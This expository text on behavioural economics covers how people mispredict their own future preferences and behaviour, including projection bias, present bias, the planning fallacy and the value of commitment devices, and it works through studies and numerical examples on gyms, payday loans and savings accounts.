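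*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people of all ages also underestimate ordinary personal change. The researchers asked more than 19,000 people between 18 and 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared answers about the same decade of life, such as 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' memories. The older people remembered more change than the younger ones predicted.

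In one of the studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. If musical tastes keep changing as they have, the first group offered too much.

The researchers compared forecasts with memories, and people may remember having changed more than they did, in which case the forecasts could be correct. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the personality results against a US survey that had measured the same people twice, about a decade apart, and found a similar amount of change to what their own participants remembered. This supports the personality results, but gives less support to those on values and musical taste, which the check did not cover. Measuring people twice can also exaggerate change, since they rarely answer a questionnaire identically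 even a week later.

Expecting no change is also different from not knowing which way one will change. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to become more or less outgoing. If he is asked to fill in a personality questionnaire as he will answer it in ten years, his best guess may be his present score. He would then seem to predict that he will stay the same, even if he is sure that he won't. Asking people whether they will still have the same favourite food or best friend avoids this problem, because they can predict a change without saying what it will be.

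A better design asks people for a forecast and returns to the same people later. Loewenstein and colleagues cite such figures for American high-school students who smoked. Among those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 per cent predicted that they might be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent were. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 68 per cent expected to be smoking, and 80 per cent still smoked at least half a pack a day. The light smokers may have failed to foresee how much they would come to want cigarettes, as projection bias implies, or they may have foreseen the craving and been too confident that they would resist it. The heavy smokers already knew the craving and were still too optimistic, so overconfidence probably accounts for some of the error in both groups.

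### A planner that predicts its own motivation

Most formal models of planning leave out changes in motivation. The planner predicts where each course of action leads, but uses its current motivation to value every outcome. In the projection bias formula, its α is 1. In *The value of foresight*, Pezzulo and Rigoli (2011) built a planner that also predicts its later motivation, and compared the two planners in simulated mazes.

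Pezzulo and Rigoli's planner has two drives, hunger and thirst, each with a level from 0 to 4. Eating lowers hunger by the amount eaten, and a drive that has reached 0 rises to 2 at the next step. The reward from food is the smaller of the amount of food and the level of hunger, so a large meal is worth little to an agent that is almost full. Water and thirst work the same way. They call the part of the planner that tracks all this a motivational forward model.

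In one maze the agent starts with hunger at 4 and thirst at 0. Each path leads first to 3 units of food. The left path then has 4 more units of food, and the right path has 2 units of water. The planner that considers only its present hunger goes left for the extra food. But the first meal reduces its hunger to 1, so the second brings a reward of only 1, for a total of 4. Thirst has risen to 2 by then, so going right brings 3 from the food and 2 from the water, for a total of 5. The planner with the motivational forward model predicts these changes and goes right, choosing water before it is thirsty.

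In another maze the agent is slightly thirsty and not hungry. It can go right for a sip of water or left for food. The planner with the forward model goes left, stores the food, and eats it at the next step, when it is hungry.

A planner with a fixed utility function needs to know what its actions lead to and how much it values each result. Pezzulo and Rigoli's planner must know four more things:

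- how strong each of its drives is now
- how the drives change as time passes
- how its own actions will change them
- how the value of each outcome depends on the drives.

In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, someone with projection bias correctly predicts the state she will be in but misjudges how much she will want things in that state. She knows how hungry she will be after the first course, but she still overestimates how much she will want the pudding. A student makes a different mistake if she takes up smoking without realising that cigarettes will make her want more of them.

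Some animals may be able to plan for a future drive, such as hunger. Raby and colleagues (2007) taught western scrub-jays, members of the crow family, to expect no breakfast under certain conditions. When the birds unexpectedly had a chance to store food, they stored more for those conditions. Researchers disagree about whether the birds anticipate their hunger as people do or rely on something simpler.

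Predicted feelings can also matter as outcomes in themselves. Pezzulo and Rigoli describe an experiment by Berns and colleagues (2006) in which some people chose a stronger electric shock immediately over a weaker one after a wait. Someone who considered only the pain of the shock would choose the weaker one. These people apparently also weighed the dread they would feel while waiting, so to predict their choices, a planner has to consider the time before an event as well as the event itself.

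The simulated planner succeeds because Pezzulo and Rigoli gave it the correct rules for hunger and thirst. The mazes show how useful such knowledge is, but not how anyone could acquire it. A person can learn the rules for hunger from thousands of meals. Someone deciding whether to have a first child has no comparable experience of her own, and she may come to care about things she would not now think to include in the forecast.

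## Predicting what one will do

A woman may know that next month she will still want to be fit and the gym will feel no worse than it does today, yet be wrong about how often she will go. Economists usually model this kind of error by assuming that a person gives extra weight to the present and misjudges how much extra weight she will give it later.

### Present bias and the belief about it

In the β-δ model, the value of a plan at date t is

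Uₜ = uₜ + β · (δ · uₜ₊₁ + δ² · uₜ₊₂ + …)

where uₜ is the enjoyment or cost felt at date t. The factor δ shrinks value by the same proportion for each further unit of delay, as in Strotz's harmony case. The factor β applies once, to everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, the person keeps to her plans. If it is below 1, she has a present bias. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001) added a second number, β̂, for the β that she expects her later self to have. A naive person has a β̂ of 1 and a sophisticated one has a β̂ equal to her true β. Anyone in between is partially naive.

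Suppose a task takes effort worth 6 on the day and brings a benefit worth 10 later, with δ = 1 and β = 0.5. A week before, a person discounts both because both are in the future, so she weighs 3 against 5 and wants to do the task. On the day, she discounts only the benefit, so she weighs 6 against 5 and declines. If she had believed her future β would be 0.7 (β̂ = 0.7), she would have expected to value the benefit at 7 and wrongly predicted that she would do the task. If β̂ had been 0.55, she would still have overestimated β, but she would have expected to value the benefit at 5.5 and correctly predicted that she would decline. A single yes-or-no prediction is therefore little evidence of how much she overestimates β.

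Many forecasts reveal more than a single one. Suppose she faces the task every day, with the effort equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In advance, she would like to do it every day. She predicts that she will do it whenever the effort is below 7, which is 70 per cent of the time, but she does it only when the effort is below 5, which is half the time. The gap between what she wants in advance and what she does depends on β, and the gap between what she wants and what she predicts depends on β̂. Researchers can measure both by asking people to choose for a later date and to predict what they would choose on that date, then letting them choose again when it arrives.

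A naive person can put off a worthwhile task indefinitely. Suppose the task costs 6 and later returns 20, the return falls by 1 for every day she waits, and she gives future costs and returns half the weight of present ones. Doing the task today is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her. Doing it tomorrow seems worth (19 − 6) / 2 = 6.5, so she waits, fully expecting to do it then. The next day she makes the same comparison with slightly lower numbers and waits again.

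Sophistication can also lead to a worse outcome. The online chapter *Commitment* describes a person with a β of 0.5 who can see only one of three films: one worth 6 today, one worth 10 next week, or one worth 16 the week after. If she is sophisticated, she knows that next week she would choose the film worth 10, because the one worth 16 would then seem worth only 8. Since the film worth 10 is worth only 5 to her today, she watches the one worth 6 now. If her β̂ were 0.7 instead, she would skip today's film, expecting to hold out for the best one, but next week she would give in and watch the film worth 10.

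### Dull work and gym visits

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, studied 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes for immediate work and sometimes for later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had to start at once, which gave an estimated β of 0.83.

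Participants' predictions of their own choices showed that they understood no more than 24 per cent of their present bias. A β of 0.83 falls short of 1 by 0.17, and 24 per cent of that is 0.04, so their predictions implied an average β̂ (the β they believed they had) of at least 0.96. In another version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin used estimates for individuals and put the share at 9 to 18 per cent. Participants also wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they chose just after working than when they chose just before, a sign of projection bias.

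The first evidence from outside the laboratory came from gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three US health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, while a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. They would have saved an average of $600 over their membership by buying passes instead.

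The obvious explanation is that these members expected to go more often, since someone who expects to go ten times a month will think a $70 fee is a bargain. But a member who knows she is lazy might also choose the flat fee, because it makes each further visit free. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they expect, because their choice of contract doesn't show it.

Economists often pay people for correct answers so that they answer carefully, but paying for correct self-predictions can change the behavior being predicted. A woman who will earn money for correctly forecasting three gym visits has a new reason to make three visits. If she wants to exercise more, she may deliberately forecast a high number to give her later self an incentive.

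Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, used two methods to get around this problem. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly go to a gym, and asked about five particular weeks. In one method, they offered coupons that paid from $1 to $7 for each day the holder went to the gym that week, and asked how much cash people would take instead. Someone who would exchange a $2-a-day coupon for $6 apparently expects to go about three times. In the other, they asked how often people would go if they had the coupon.

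People overestimated their attendance. Their first forecasts, made near the start of the semester, were between 2.5 and 5.5 times the actual number of visits. A month later the forecasts were lower, but still two to four times the actual number. Acland and Levy took this as evidence of partial naivety. They also noted that the forecasts may have fallen because people had at first misjudged how busy they would be, which would not be an error about self-control.

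Acland and Levy also paid half the participants $100 to go to the gym twice a week during the month between the two forecasts. They reported that the payments created a habit the participants had failed to predict. But *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* argues that Acland and Levy misreported their estimates, and that the correct figures don't confirm a habit. If so, the participants were right not to predict one. The finding that participants overestimated their attendance is a separate result.

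New gym members make a similar mistake. One group planned an average of three visits a week, but went about twice in the first week and were down to one visit a week by the end of the second month.

### Borrowers who know they will be back

Payday loans are small loans that the borrower must repay on her next payday. They typically cost $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, and many borrowers take out another as soon as they have repaid the last. Critics say that borrowers don't expect to do this. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Kim and colleagues tested this claim with customers of a large payday lender.

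Researchers surveyed payday borrowers at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019 and got 1,205 usable responses. Borrowers estimated the probability that they would take out another payday loan from any lender within eight weeks, and the researchers then checked a state database to see who had. The average forecast was 70 per cent. Of the borrowers who received no reward for staying out of debt, 74 per cent borrowed again.

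The result surprised specialists. The researchers told 103 academics, regulators and other experts that borrowers had about a 70 per cent chance of borrowing again, and asked them to guess what chance borrowers would give themselves. The average guess was 40 per cent.

Allcott and colleagues estimated that β was between 0.74 and 0.83, so these borrowers were at least as present-biased as the people doing transcription. But their average β̂ was between 0.76 and 0.87, only slightly above β. The researchers inferred β̂ from how much borrowers would give up to be offered a reward for avoiding further loans. The two groups had similar self-control problems and differed mainly in whether they knew about them.

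An average forecast can be accurate even when many individual forecasts are wrong. When asked about the past, 36 per cent of borrowers said they had taken out payday loans more often than they expected, 25 per cent said less often, and 39 per cent about as often. More borrowers had apparently expected too few loans than too many, which fits the slight optimism in the forecasts.

The estimates also depend on treating every misprediction as an error about β. The model would therefore classify a borrower as naive if she foresaw her own impatience perfectly but got fewer hours at work than she expected, or forgot that her car insurance was due.

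People also predict their phone use fairly well. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited American adults who let an app record their screen time, and focused on web browsers and five popular apps, including Facebook and YouTube. The experiment had 1,933 participants, according to a later account, the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). Those in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent.

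The same experiment shows that a correct forecast doesn't always affect behaviour. Some participants learned three weeks in advance that they would be paid $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their phone use. The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, and use stayed 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after it ended. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. Someone who acts on such a prediction should start cutting down before the payments begin, to make the later reduction easier. Yet Allcott and colleagues found that participants cut down in advance by only 12 per cent as much as the researchers' model implied, and possibly not at all. They seemed to know that phone use is a habit but ignored this when deciding how much to use their phones.

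### Whether experience teaches

Payday borrowers who had taken three loans or fewer in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while those who had taken four or more were close to correct on average. The ratio of β to β̂, which is 1 for a sophisticated person, was between 0.79 and 0.89 for the inexperienced quarter of borrowers and about 0.83 to 0.87 for the transcription workers in the laboratory. Inexperienced borrowers therefore predicted their own behavior about as poorly as the transcription workers did.

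Experience was not randomly assigned, so frequent borrowers may have differed from other borrowers from the start. Allcott and colleagues give two reasons to think that the frequent borrowers learned. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for income, credit score and loan size. Also, in their model, people who foresee their present bias take out fewer repeat loans, so without learning, frequent borrowers should have been more naive than other borrowers.

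The borrowers' learning applied only to familiar conditions. The researchers offered some of them $100 if they avoided payday loans for eight weeks. Borrowers predicted that this offer would lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent, but 70 per cent of those who received it still borrowed. Compared with the control group, the offer reduced borrowing by about 4 percentage points rather than the predicted 20, and experienced borrowers were no better at predicting the effect.

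Some borrowers may have forgotten the offer and failed to predict that they would forget it. Recipients claimed only 44 per cent of the $100 gift cards, although they were short of money and had received two reminders.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that people learn about themselves when the stakes are high, the feedback is clear, and the situation keeps recurring. A borrower who misjudges herself pays another fee within weeks, whereas a gym member who stays at home loses a few dollars and may never count her visits. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised to fit settings that also differ in other ways. The stakes were low for phone users, yet they predicted their use well, probably because it was steady and the researchers reminded them of it before each forecast. Even with these reminders, they still underestimated their use by a few minutes in every survey.

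Familiarity may matter as much as the stakes. The phone users and experienced borrowers predicted that they would keep doing what they already did. The Berkeley participants and the borrowers who expected $100 to keep them out of debt predicted a change, and both groups were far too optimistic. The transcription workers are harder to fit into this pattern, since their work went on for weeks.

### Late theses

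Another common error is to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when one knows that similar tasks took longer than planned. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In 1994 Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Even when asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible, they gave an average of only 48.6 days. About 30 per cent finished within the time they had predicted.

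Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In another study, students gave dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure of finishing a project. Only 13 per cent finished by the first date, 19 per cent by the second, and fewer than half by the third.

A thesis can be late with or without present bias. One student plans to start on Monday, watches television all week and starts the following Monday. Another starts on time, but her laptop breaks and the library is slow to find a book. The first student mispredicted her own choices, while the second underestimated how long the work would take. The completion date alone doesn't show which happened, and the remedies differ. A student who works steadily needs a longer schedule, but one who keeps putting off the start may respond to a longer schedule by starting later.

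People often know their past record but discount it when making predictions. Canadian taxpayers in a survey published in 1997 correctly remembered when they had filed earlier tax forms, but they expected to be quicker this time and were about a week later than they predicted. One explanation is that people take credit for tasks that went well and blame delays on outside events. If a cold delayed last year's form and a house move delayed the one before, neither seems relevant to this year's. Another explanation is that people forget how long tasks took, though this can't explain the taxpayers' error.

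Outside observers are less prone to this optimism and tend to overestimate how long another person will take. They usually don't know her plan, so they rely mostly on how long such tasks take and what might go wrong. They also have no reason to excuse her earlier delays. But they may not know that she has already done half the reading or is unusually keen to finish, which could make them too pessimistic.

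Students in one class had to choose a company and email their choice to the instructor by a deadline. In a survey, they predicted on average that they would do so 22 days early and that their classmates would do so 9 days early. The emails arrived 7 days early on average, so the students' forecasts were too optimistic by 15 days for themselves and by 2 days for their classmates. They evidently had a good idea of how students behave but didn't apply it to themselves.

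### Forecasting from the record

In reference class forecasting, a planner judges herself more as an observer would. She looks at how long similar tasks took and bases her forecast for the new task on those times. Suppose a student thinks her next essay will take a week, but her last five took 9, 10, 12, 15 and 21 days. The median, 12 days, is a better single forecast than 7. For roughly a four-in-five chance of finishing on time, she should allow 15 days, since four of the five essays took no longer than that.

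The difficulty in predicting from past tasks is deciding which ones are similar to the new one. If a student counts every essay she has written since school, many will be too easy to be informative. If she counts only long history essays written during a house move, she may have a single case. She can also choose the set to get the answer she wants, for example by leaving out an essay that took 21 days on the grounds that she was ill. For a first thesis, she has no record of her own and would have to use other students' times, which averaged 55.5 days in a 1994 study.

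The taxpayers showed that knowing one's past record isn't enough. A prediction has to start from that record instead of an imagined schedule, and intending to work harder isn't a good enough reason to adjust it. Phone use was steady enough that participants could probably have avoided most of their small error by repeating the figure from the previous three weeks.

A planner can also try to make her behaviour fit the forecast. In some experiments, people specified when, where and how they would do a task. This made their predictions even more optimistic, but they also started sooner and had fewer interruptions. Their predictions were less biased than those of people who had made no such plan.

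A record is most useful while conditions stay the same. If the office worker has eaten a donut on 18 of the last 20 mornings, she should expect to eat one tomorrow, however firmly she intends to refuse. But those mornings don't show what she would do if each donut cost her $100, and the payday borrowers' mistake suggests that she shouldn't trust her guess. She would do better to try a penalty for a couple of weeks and count the donuts she eats.

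## Working out what a precommitment is worth

A woman has put money aside for a course she wants to take next year. Her bank offers her an account that she can't withdraw from until then. If she uses it, she won't be able to spend the money on a holiday in March, but she also won't be able to use it to replace her boiler if it breaks. To decide whether the account is worth having, she has to predict how likely she is to spend the money on a holiday without the account, how likely the boiler is to break, and how much each would matter.

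### The gain, the risk and the price

Let p be the chance that the plan becomes a bad one for her later self, perhaps because the boiler has broken or she has lost interest in the course. She would then want to drop the plan and use the money for something better, but the account prevents this, and she loses L. Her expected loss from this risk is pL.

The plan stays good with a chance of 1 − p, but she may still give in and go on holiday. Let q be the chance that she gives in if nothing stops her, and G what she gains if the account stops her. If she would have kept the money anyway, the account makes no difference, so her average gain is (1 − p)qG. She also pays a price, c, for binding herself, such as lower interest or an afternoon of paperwork. The value of the precommitment is

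V = (1 − p)qG − pL − c

Suppose G = 10, L = 30, c = 0.5 and q = 0.5. If p is 0.05, V = 4.75 − 1.5 − 0.5 = +2.75, so she should use the account. If p is 0.20, V = 4 − 6 − 0.5 = −2.5, so she should not. She breaks even when p is about 0.13. Even someone who gives in half the time should therefore not commit if the plan has more than about a 13 per cent chance of going bad and being stuck with it would be this costly.

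The formula assumes that a free later self drops a bad plan, but some people finish courses they hate out of stubbornness. If she would stick to a bad plan half the time even when free, the account would cause only half of the loss, and at p = 0.20, V would be 4 − 3 − 0.5 = +0.5. The formula also measures L by what the later self prefers, which is open to dispute.

### Errors about change and errors about temptation

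With these numbers, each percentage point added to p lowers V by 0.35, while each point added to q raises it by less than 0.1. She therefore needs a more precise forecast of whether the plan will go bad than of whether she will be tempted.

A person who underestimates how likely her preferences are to change will commit herself too often. If p is really 0.20 but she thinks it is 0.05, she expects to gain 2.75 from the account but loses 2.5 on average. Projection bias makes this mistake likely, because someone who expects her tastes to stay much the same will rarely expect to stop wanting what she planned.

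A person who underestimates temptation will commit herself too rarely. Suppose p is 0.05 and q is 0.5, but she thinks q is 0.1. She calculates that V = 0.95 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.05 and turns down an account that would have been worth 2.75 to her. At this p, she should use the account if she expects to give in more than about 21 per cent of the time.

These two errors can cancel out. If p is 0.20 and q is 0.5, but she believes they are 0.05 and 0.1, she turns down the account, which is the right decision. Learning more about herself can then lead her to a worse choice. If she learns how often she gives in, but not how often her plans go bad, she will take the account and be worse off.

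She may also misjudge G and L. The impact bias would tend to inflate both, and doubling both rarely changes whether V is positive, though it makes the price c look less important. Exaggerating only one is worse. If she vividly imagines finishing the course but never pictures the broken boiler, she may think G is 20 when it is 10. At p = 0.20, the account then seems to be worth +1.5 when it is worth −2.5.

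How much an agent values a precommitment depends on when it can make one. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) reviews simulations of agents that learn from rewards and discount the future in a way that produces preference reversals. The most impulsive agents had the strongest overall preference for precommitment, but only if they could bind themselves long before the temptation arrived. When the temptation was close, it already outweighed the larger, later reward.

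But a longer wait also gives the plan more time to go bad. Suppose the chance of that is 1 per cent a month. With the other numbers unchanged, p stays below the break-even point for 13 months and passes it in the fourteenth. A woman who gives in to temptation half the time should then be willing to lock her money away for a year, but not for two.

### Penalties that are slightly too small

The account makes giving in impossible. A person who instead promises to pay a friend if she gives in also has to predict how large the penalty must be to stop her.

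In the earlier example, a task takes 6 units of effort on the day and returns 10 later. A woman whose true β is 0.5, but who thinks it will be 0.55, correctly expects not to do the task, so she arranges to incur a penalty of 1 later if she fails. She now expects to compare the effort of 6 with 0.55 × (10 + 1) = 6.05, and concludes she will do the task. On the day she compares it with 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, doesn't do the task, and incurs the penalty.

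She would have been better off knowing less about herself, because if she had believed she had no present bias, she would have set no penalty and lost only the benefit of the task. The table shows what happens if she always chooses the smallest penalty she thinks will work. The last column gives the result as she would judge it in advance, without present bias.

| Believed β̂ | Penalty she sets | Does the task? | Result |
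|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | 0 |
| 0.6 | none | no | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.91 | no | −0.91 |
| 0.51 | 1.76 | no | −1.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | yes | +4 |

Her result gets worse as her belief approaches the truth, then improves sharply when she reaches it. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, proved a general version of this for people trying to avoid a harmful product. In their model, the worst beliefs are very close to the person's true preferences but assign zero probability to those preferences. They conclude that teaching consumers about their taste for immediate gratification can make them worse off.

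One of their examples is a football fan who buys a small bag of crisps so that she won't eat too many. At half time she drives to the supermarket for more, so she eats the crisps and also misses the start of the second half. A gambler can make the same mistake if she bans herself from nearby casinos but not one an hour away.

The result depends on the freedom to choose a penalty that seems only just large enough. If the friend will only accept a bet of 5, the woman with a β̂ of 0.55 will bet 5 and do the task. A weak penalty can also help when the behaviour comes in degrees. It might get a student to study for two hours instead of one, even if she had hoped for three.

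Doubt can also protect her. If she thinks her β is probably 0.55 but might be 0.5, she has a reason to set the penalty at 2. In this example a larger penalty has no downside if it works, so even a small doubt should be enough. Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that stronger commitments cost more to set up, so a person must think a lower β more likely before she pays for one. They found that she is never worse off for putting more probability on her true β and less on other values.

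A planner shouldn't simply choose an enormous penalty, because she may incur it for reasons unrelated to temptation. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she will be too ill to do the task, her average loss from illness is 0.4 if the penalty is 2, and 20 if the penalty is 100.

### Keeping options open

In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave a formal account of why people value options they may never use. Suppose a woman is choosing between a gym with a pool and one with a climbing wall, and is equally likely to feel like swimming or climbing when she goes. The activity she feels like is worth $10 to her and the other is worth $2, so a visit to either gym is worth $6 on average. A visit to a gym with both is worth $10, because she can decide when she gets there. She should be willing to pay up to $4 more per visit for it, even though she will only do one activity each time. Kreps showed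 that people with preferences like hers act as if they don't know their future tastes but expect to choose well once they do.

An option can also do harm just by being there. A student may be able to resist the television, but find it tiring to resist. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, use a model that covers both uncertainty and this kind of temptation. The value of a set of options E is

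W(E) = Σ pₛ · [max(Uₛ + Tₛ) − max Tₛ]

where pₛ is the chance of each situation s, Uₛ is how good an option is apart from temptation, and Tₛ is how tempting it is. Each maximum is over the options in E.

Suppose there is only one situation, in which studying has a U of 10 and a T of 0, and television has a U of 4 and a T of 3. With both available, the student chooses studying, because its U and T add up to 10 and television's add up to 7. Resisting the television lowers the evening's value by 3, to 7. If she gives the television away, the evening is worth 10, so she gains 3 from removing an option she would never have chosen. If there are several situations and television is the best option in some of them, such as when she is ill, she also has a reason to keep it.

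In an earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people who want to remove options for this reason. Her participants did a tedious task, during which they could be tempted to read a story. She asked whether they wanted access to the story, then randomly gave it to some who had preferred not to have it, so she could observe whether they resisted.

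The formula for V leaves out this benefit, which equals (1 − p)(1 − q)r, where r is the burden of resisting. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.1, the account was worth −1.05. If the burden of resisting the holiday is 2 for the woman, the extra term is 0.95 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.71, and V rises to 0.66. She should then use the account, even though she would probably have kept the money without it.

Most people want some commitment and some flexibility. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the economists Amador, Werning and Angeletos studied how a person should limit her own future spending if she expects to be tempted but also to learn something about her needs. They found that the best limits always include a minimum amount of saving. Temptation in their model pushes people only towards spending, so a person has little reason to stop her later self from saving more.

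Choosing the minimum still involves a compromise. Suppose the woman wants to save $300 in an ordinary month and $150 in an expensive one, but temptation would make her save $100 less each time. A $150 minimum makes her save the right amount in expensive months but has no effect in ordinary ones, when she would save $200 anyway. A $300 minimum makes her save the right amount in ordinary months but $150 too much in expensive ones.

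She could solve this by allowing exceptions for expensive months, but someone would have to check that the month was really expensive. A bank can ask for a plumber's bill, but it can't easily check whether she has stopped caring about the course, and a later self who wants a holiday may claim that she has.

### Why so few people buy commitment

If people have self-control problems and know it, firms should be able to sell them ways to restrict their own choices. Yet Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observed that very few commitment products have reached the market without help from behavioural economists or their students. Even in experiments, usually only a minority of people choose to bind themselves, and they rarely pay much to do so.

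Laibson calculated what commitment would be worth to someone with a β of 0.7 who has to do an hour's work, such as the paperwork for a pension plan. The hour of her time is worth $20 on average, but its value varies with how busy she is, and each day of delay costs her $5. In his main example, the hour is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $40.

She can commit to doing the paperwork tomorrow, which will cost her $20 on average. If she doesn't commit and knows her own β, she will do it on the first day when the effort would cost her less than about $14.70. Including the days of delay, she can expect a total cost of about $16, so she is better off without the deadline. Someone with no present bias would expect a cost of $15. Her procrastination therefore costs her only about $1, while a deadline might force her to do the paperwork on her busiest day.

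A deadline would help her if the effort varied less. Suppose it always lies between $18 and $22. She now gains little by waiting for a quiet day, but she still puts the paperwork off, and can expect a total cost of about $23.70. A deadline would save her about $3.70. But if arranging one that she couldn't ignore took $5 worth of time and trouble, she still wouldn't do it.

A partly naive person would pay even less for the deadline than the sophisticated person, although she needs it far more. If she thinks her β is 0.85, she expects a total cost of only $20.40 and would pay at most 40 cents for the deadline. But under these assumptions she would never do the paperwork, because every day she would wrongly expect to do it soon.

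In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion under more general assumptions. They showed that people should usually reject all commitment contracts if the plan is at least as likely to be a bad idea on the day as to be a good idea that they fail to carry out. In the notation above, this condition is p ≥ (1 − p)q.

Suppose a gym visit brings a later benefit of $8, and the effort is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10. A woman who thinks her β is 0.8 expects to go when the effort is below $6.40, but wants to go whenever it is below $8. If she were forced to go every day, she would gain an average of 80 cents on the 16 per cent of days when the effort is between $6.40 and $8, and lose an average of $1 on the 20 per cent of days when it is above $8. Overall, she would lose about 7 cents a day.

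The gain is small because people skip exercise on the days when it takes the most effort. G therefore has to be the gain on those days, which may be much less than the value of an average visit. A planner who judges by the general benefits of exercise will overestimate the gain from being forced to go.

Laibson later suggested in *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) that people do get a lot of commitment, but not as a separate product. He points out that most firms push employees to work, much as teachers push students, rather than letting them produce as little as they want and paying them for what they make. A person who joins such a firm indirectly chooses to limit her own freedom, although the firm doesn't advertise this as a benefit and she may have joined only for the salary.

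### When people get the offer

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a savings account much like the one in the example. A bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. Twenty-eight per cent of them opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group.

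The account clearly helped people save, but it may not have attracted the people with self-control problems. According to Carrera and colleagues, women whose answers to questions about money showed present bias were more likely to open an account. There was no such link among men, or for questions about rice or ice cream.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine, and those who failed lost their deposits to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted. Smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect was still there in a surprise test after a year. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, roughly a quarter of them quit because of it. The rest gained nothing, and some lost their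 deposits.

A later savings experiment produced many more failures. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered randomly chosen low-income people an account with regular instalments and let them choose both the savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The offer greatly increased average savings, but 55 per cent of those who opened an account broke their plan and lost money.

John suggests that many of the people who broke their commitments had chosen penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems, as Heidhues and Kőszegi's model would predict. Some may instead have lost income or had an unexpected bill that made the plan a bad one. But people who expected to break their commitments more than half the time would be unlikely to have signed up, so most of them probably underestimated either how tempted they would be or how much their circumstances would change.

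The best evidence on who chooses commitment comes from a study by Carrera and colleagues, who asked 1,248 members of a US gym to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went a set number of times in the next four weeks. Since nobody could earn more by taking the conditional payment, it should appeal only to people who want an incentive to exercise. It was chosen by 64 per cent of members when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12, and 32 per cent when it was 16.

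This high take-up probably overstates the demand for commitment. The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent chose that. About half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, and hardly anyone can have wanted both.

Carrera and colleagues found no sign that people had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. Expecting to stay below the limit anyway does not fully explain why people took the contracts for fewer visits, since those who expected to go much more often were almost as likely to accept. The researchers think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth or tended to accept whatever was on offer.

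Such mistakes can make an unpopular product look more popular than it is. If only 5 per cent of people want a contract but everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, 14 per cent will take it, most of whom don't want it.

The researchers also told a random half of the participants about their own past visits. In later rounds, they added that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This information made people more aware of their present bias but less likely to take a contract to exercise more. People who realise that they may not go even with $80 at stake have a good reason to refuse the contract.

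People randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. But the researchers estimate that people who chose a contract were worse off on average, by about $8 for the 8-visit target, $19 for the 12-visit target and $11 for the 16-visit target. Someone who just missed the target lost $80, and at the estimated health benefit of $9.66 a visit, offsetting that loss would take more than eight extra visits.

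Paying people a few dollars for every visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently. It leaves them more flexibility, because someone who misses a day through illness loses only that day's payment. But people can't easily arrange this for themselves, because somebody has to provide the money.

Carrera and colleagues say that their results may not apply to other contracts or behaviours. They describe a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in which workers with self-control problems were more likely to choose commitment, but only after trying the contracts several times. Practice may therefore help people judge whether they need a commitment.

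### People who are unsure what they will do

In most experiments on self-prediction, participants give a single number. A person who says she will do 50 tasks may think this is the most likely outcome but give it only a 40 per cent chance, and expect to do fewer otherwise. If she then does 40, calling her naive would be wrong.

Coutts and Toussaert therefore designed an experiment in which participants also state how likely they think each outcome is. Participants choose how many screens, from 10 to 100, of a dull computer task to do a week later. They predict what they will choose on the day, and then choose again when it comes. They can pay a penny for each option they want to remove from the later choice, or for each extra option they want to keep.

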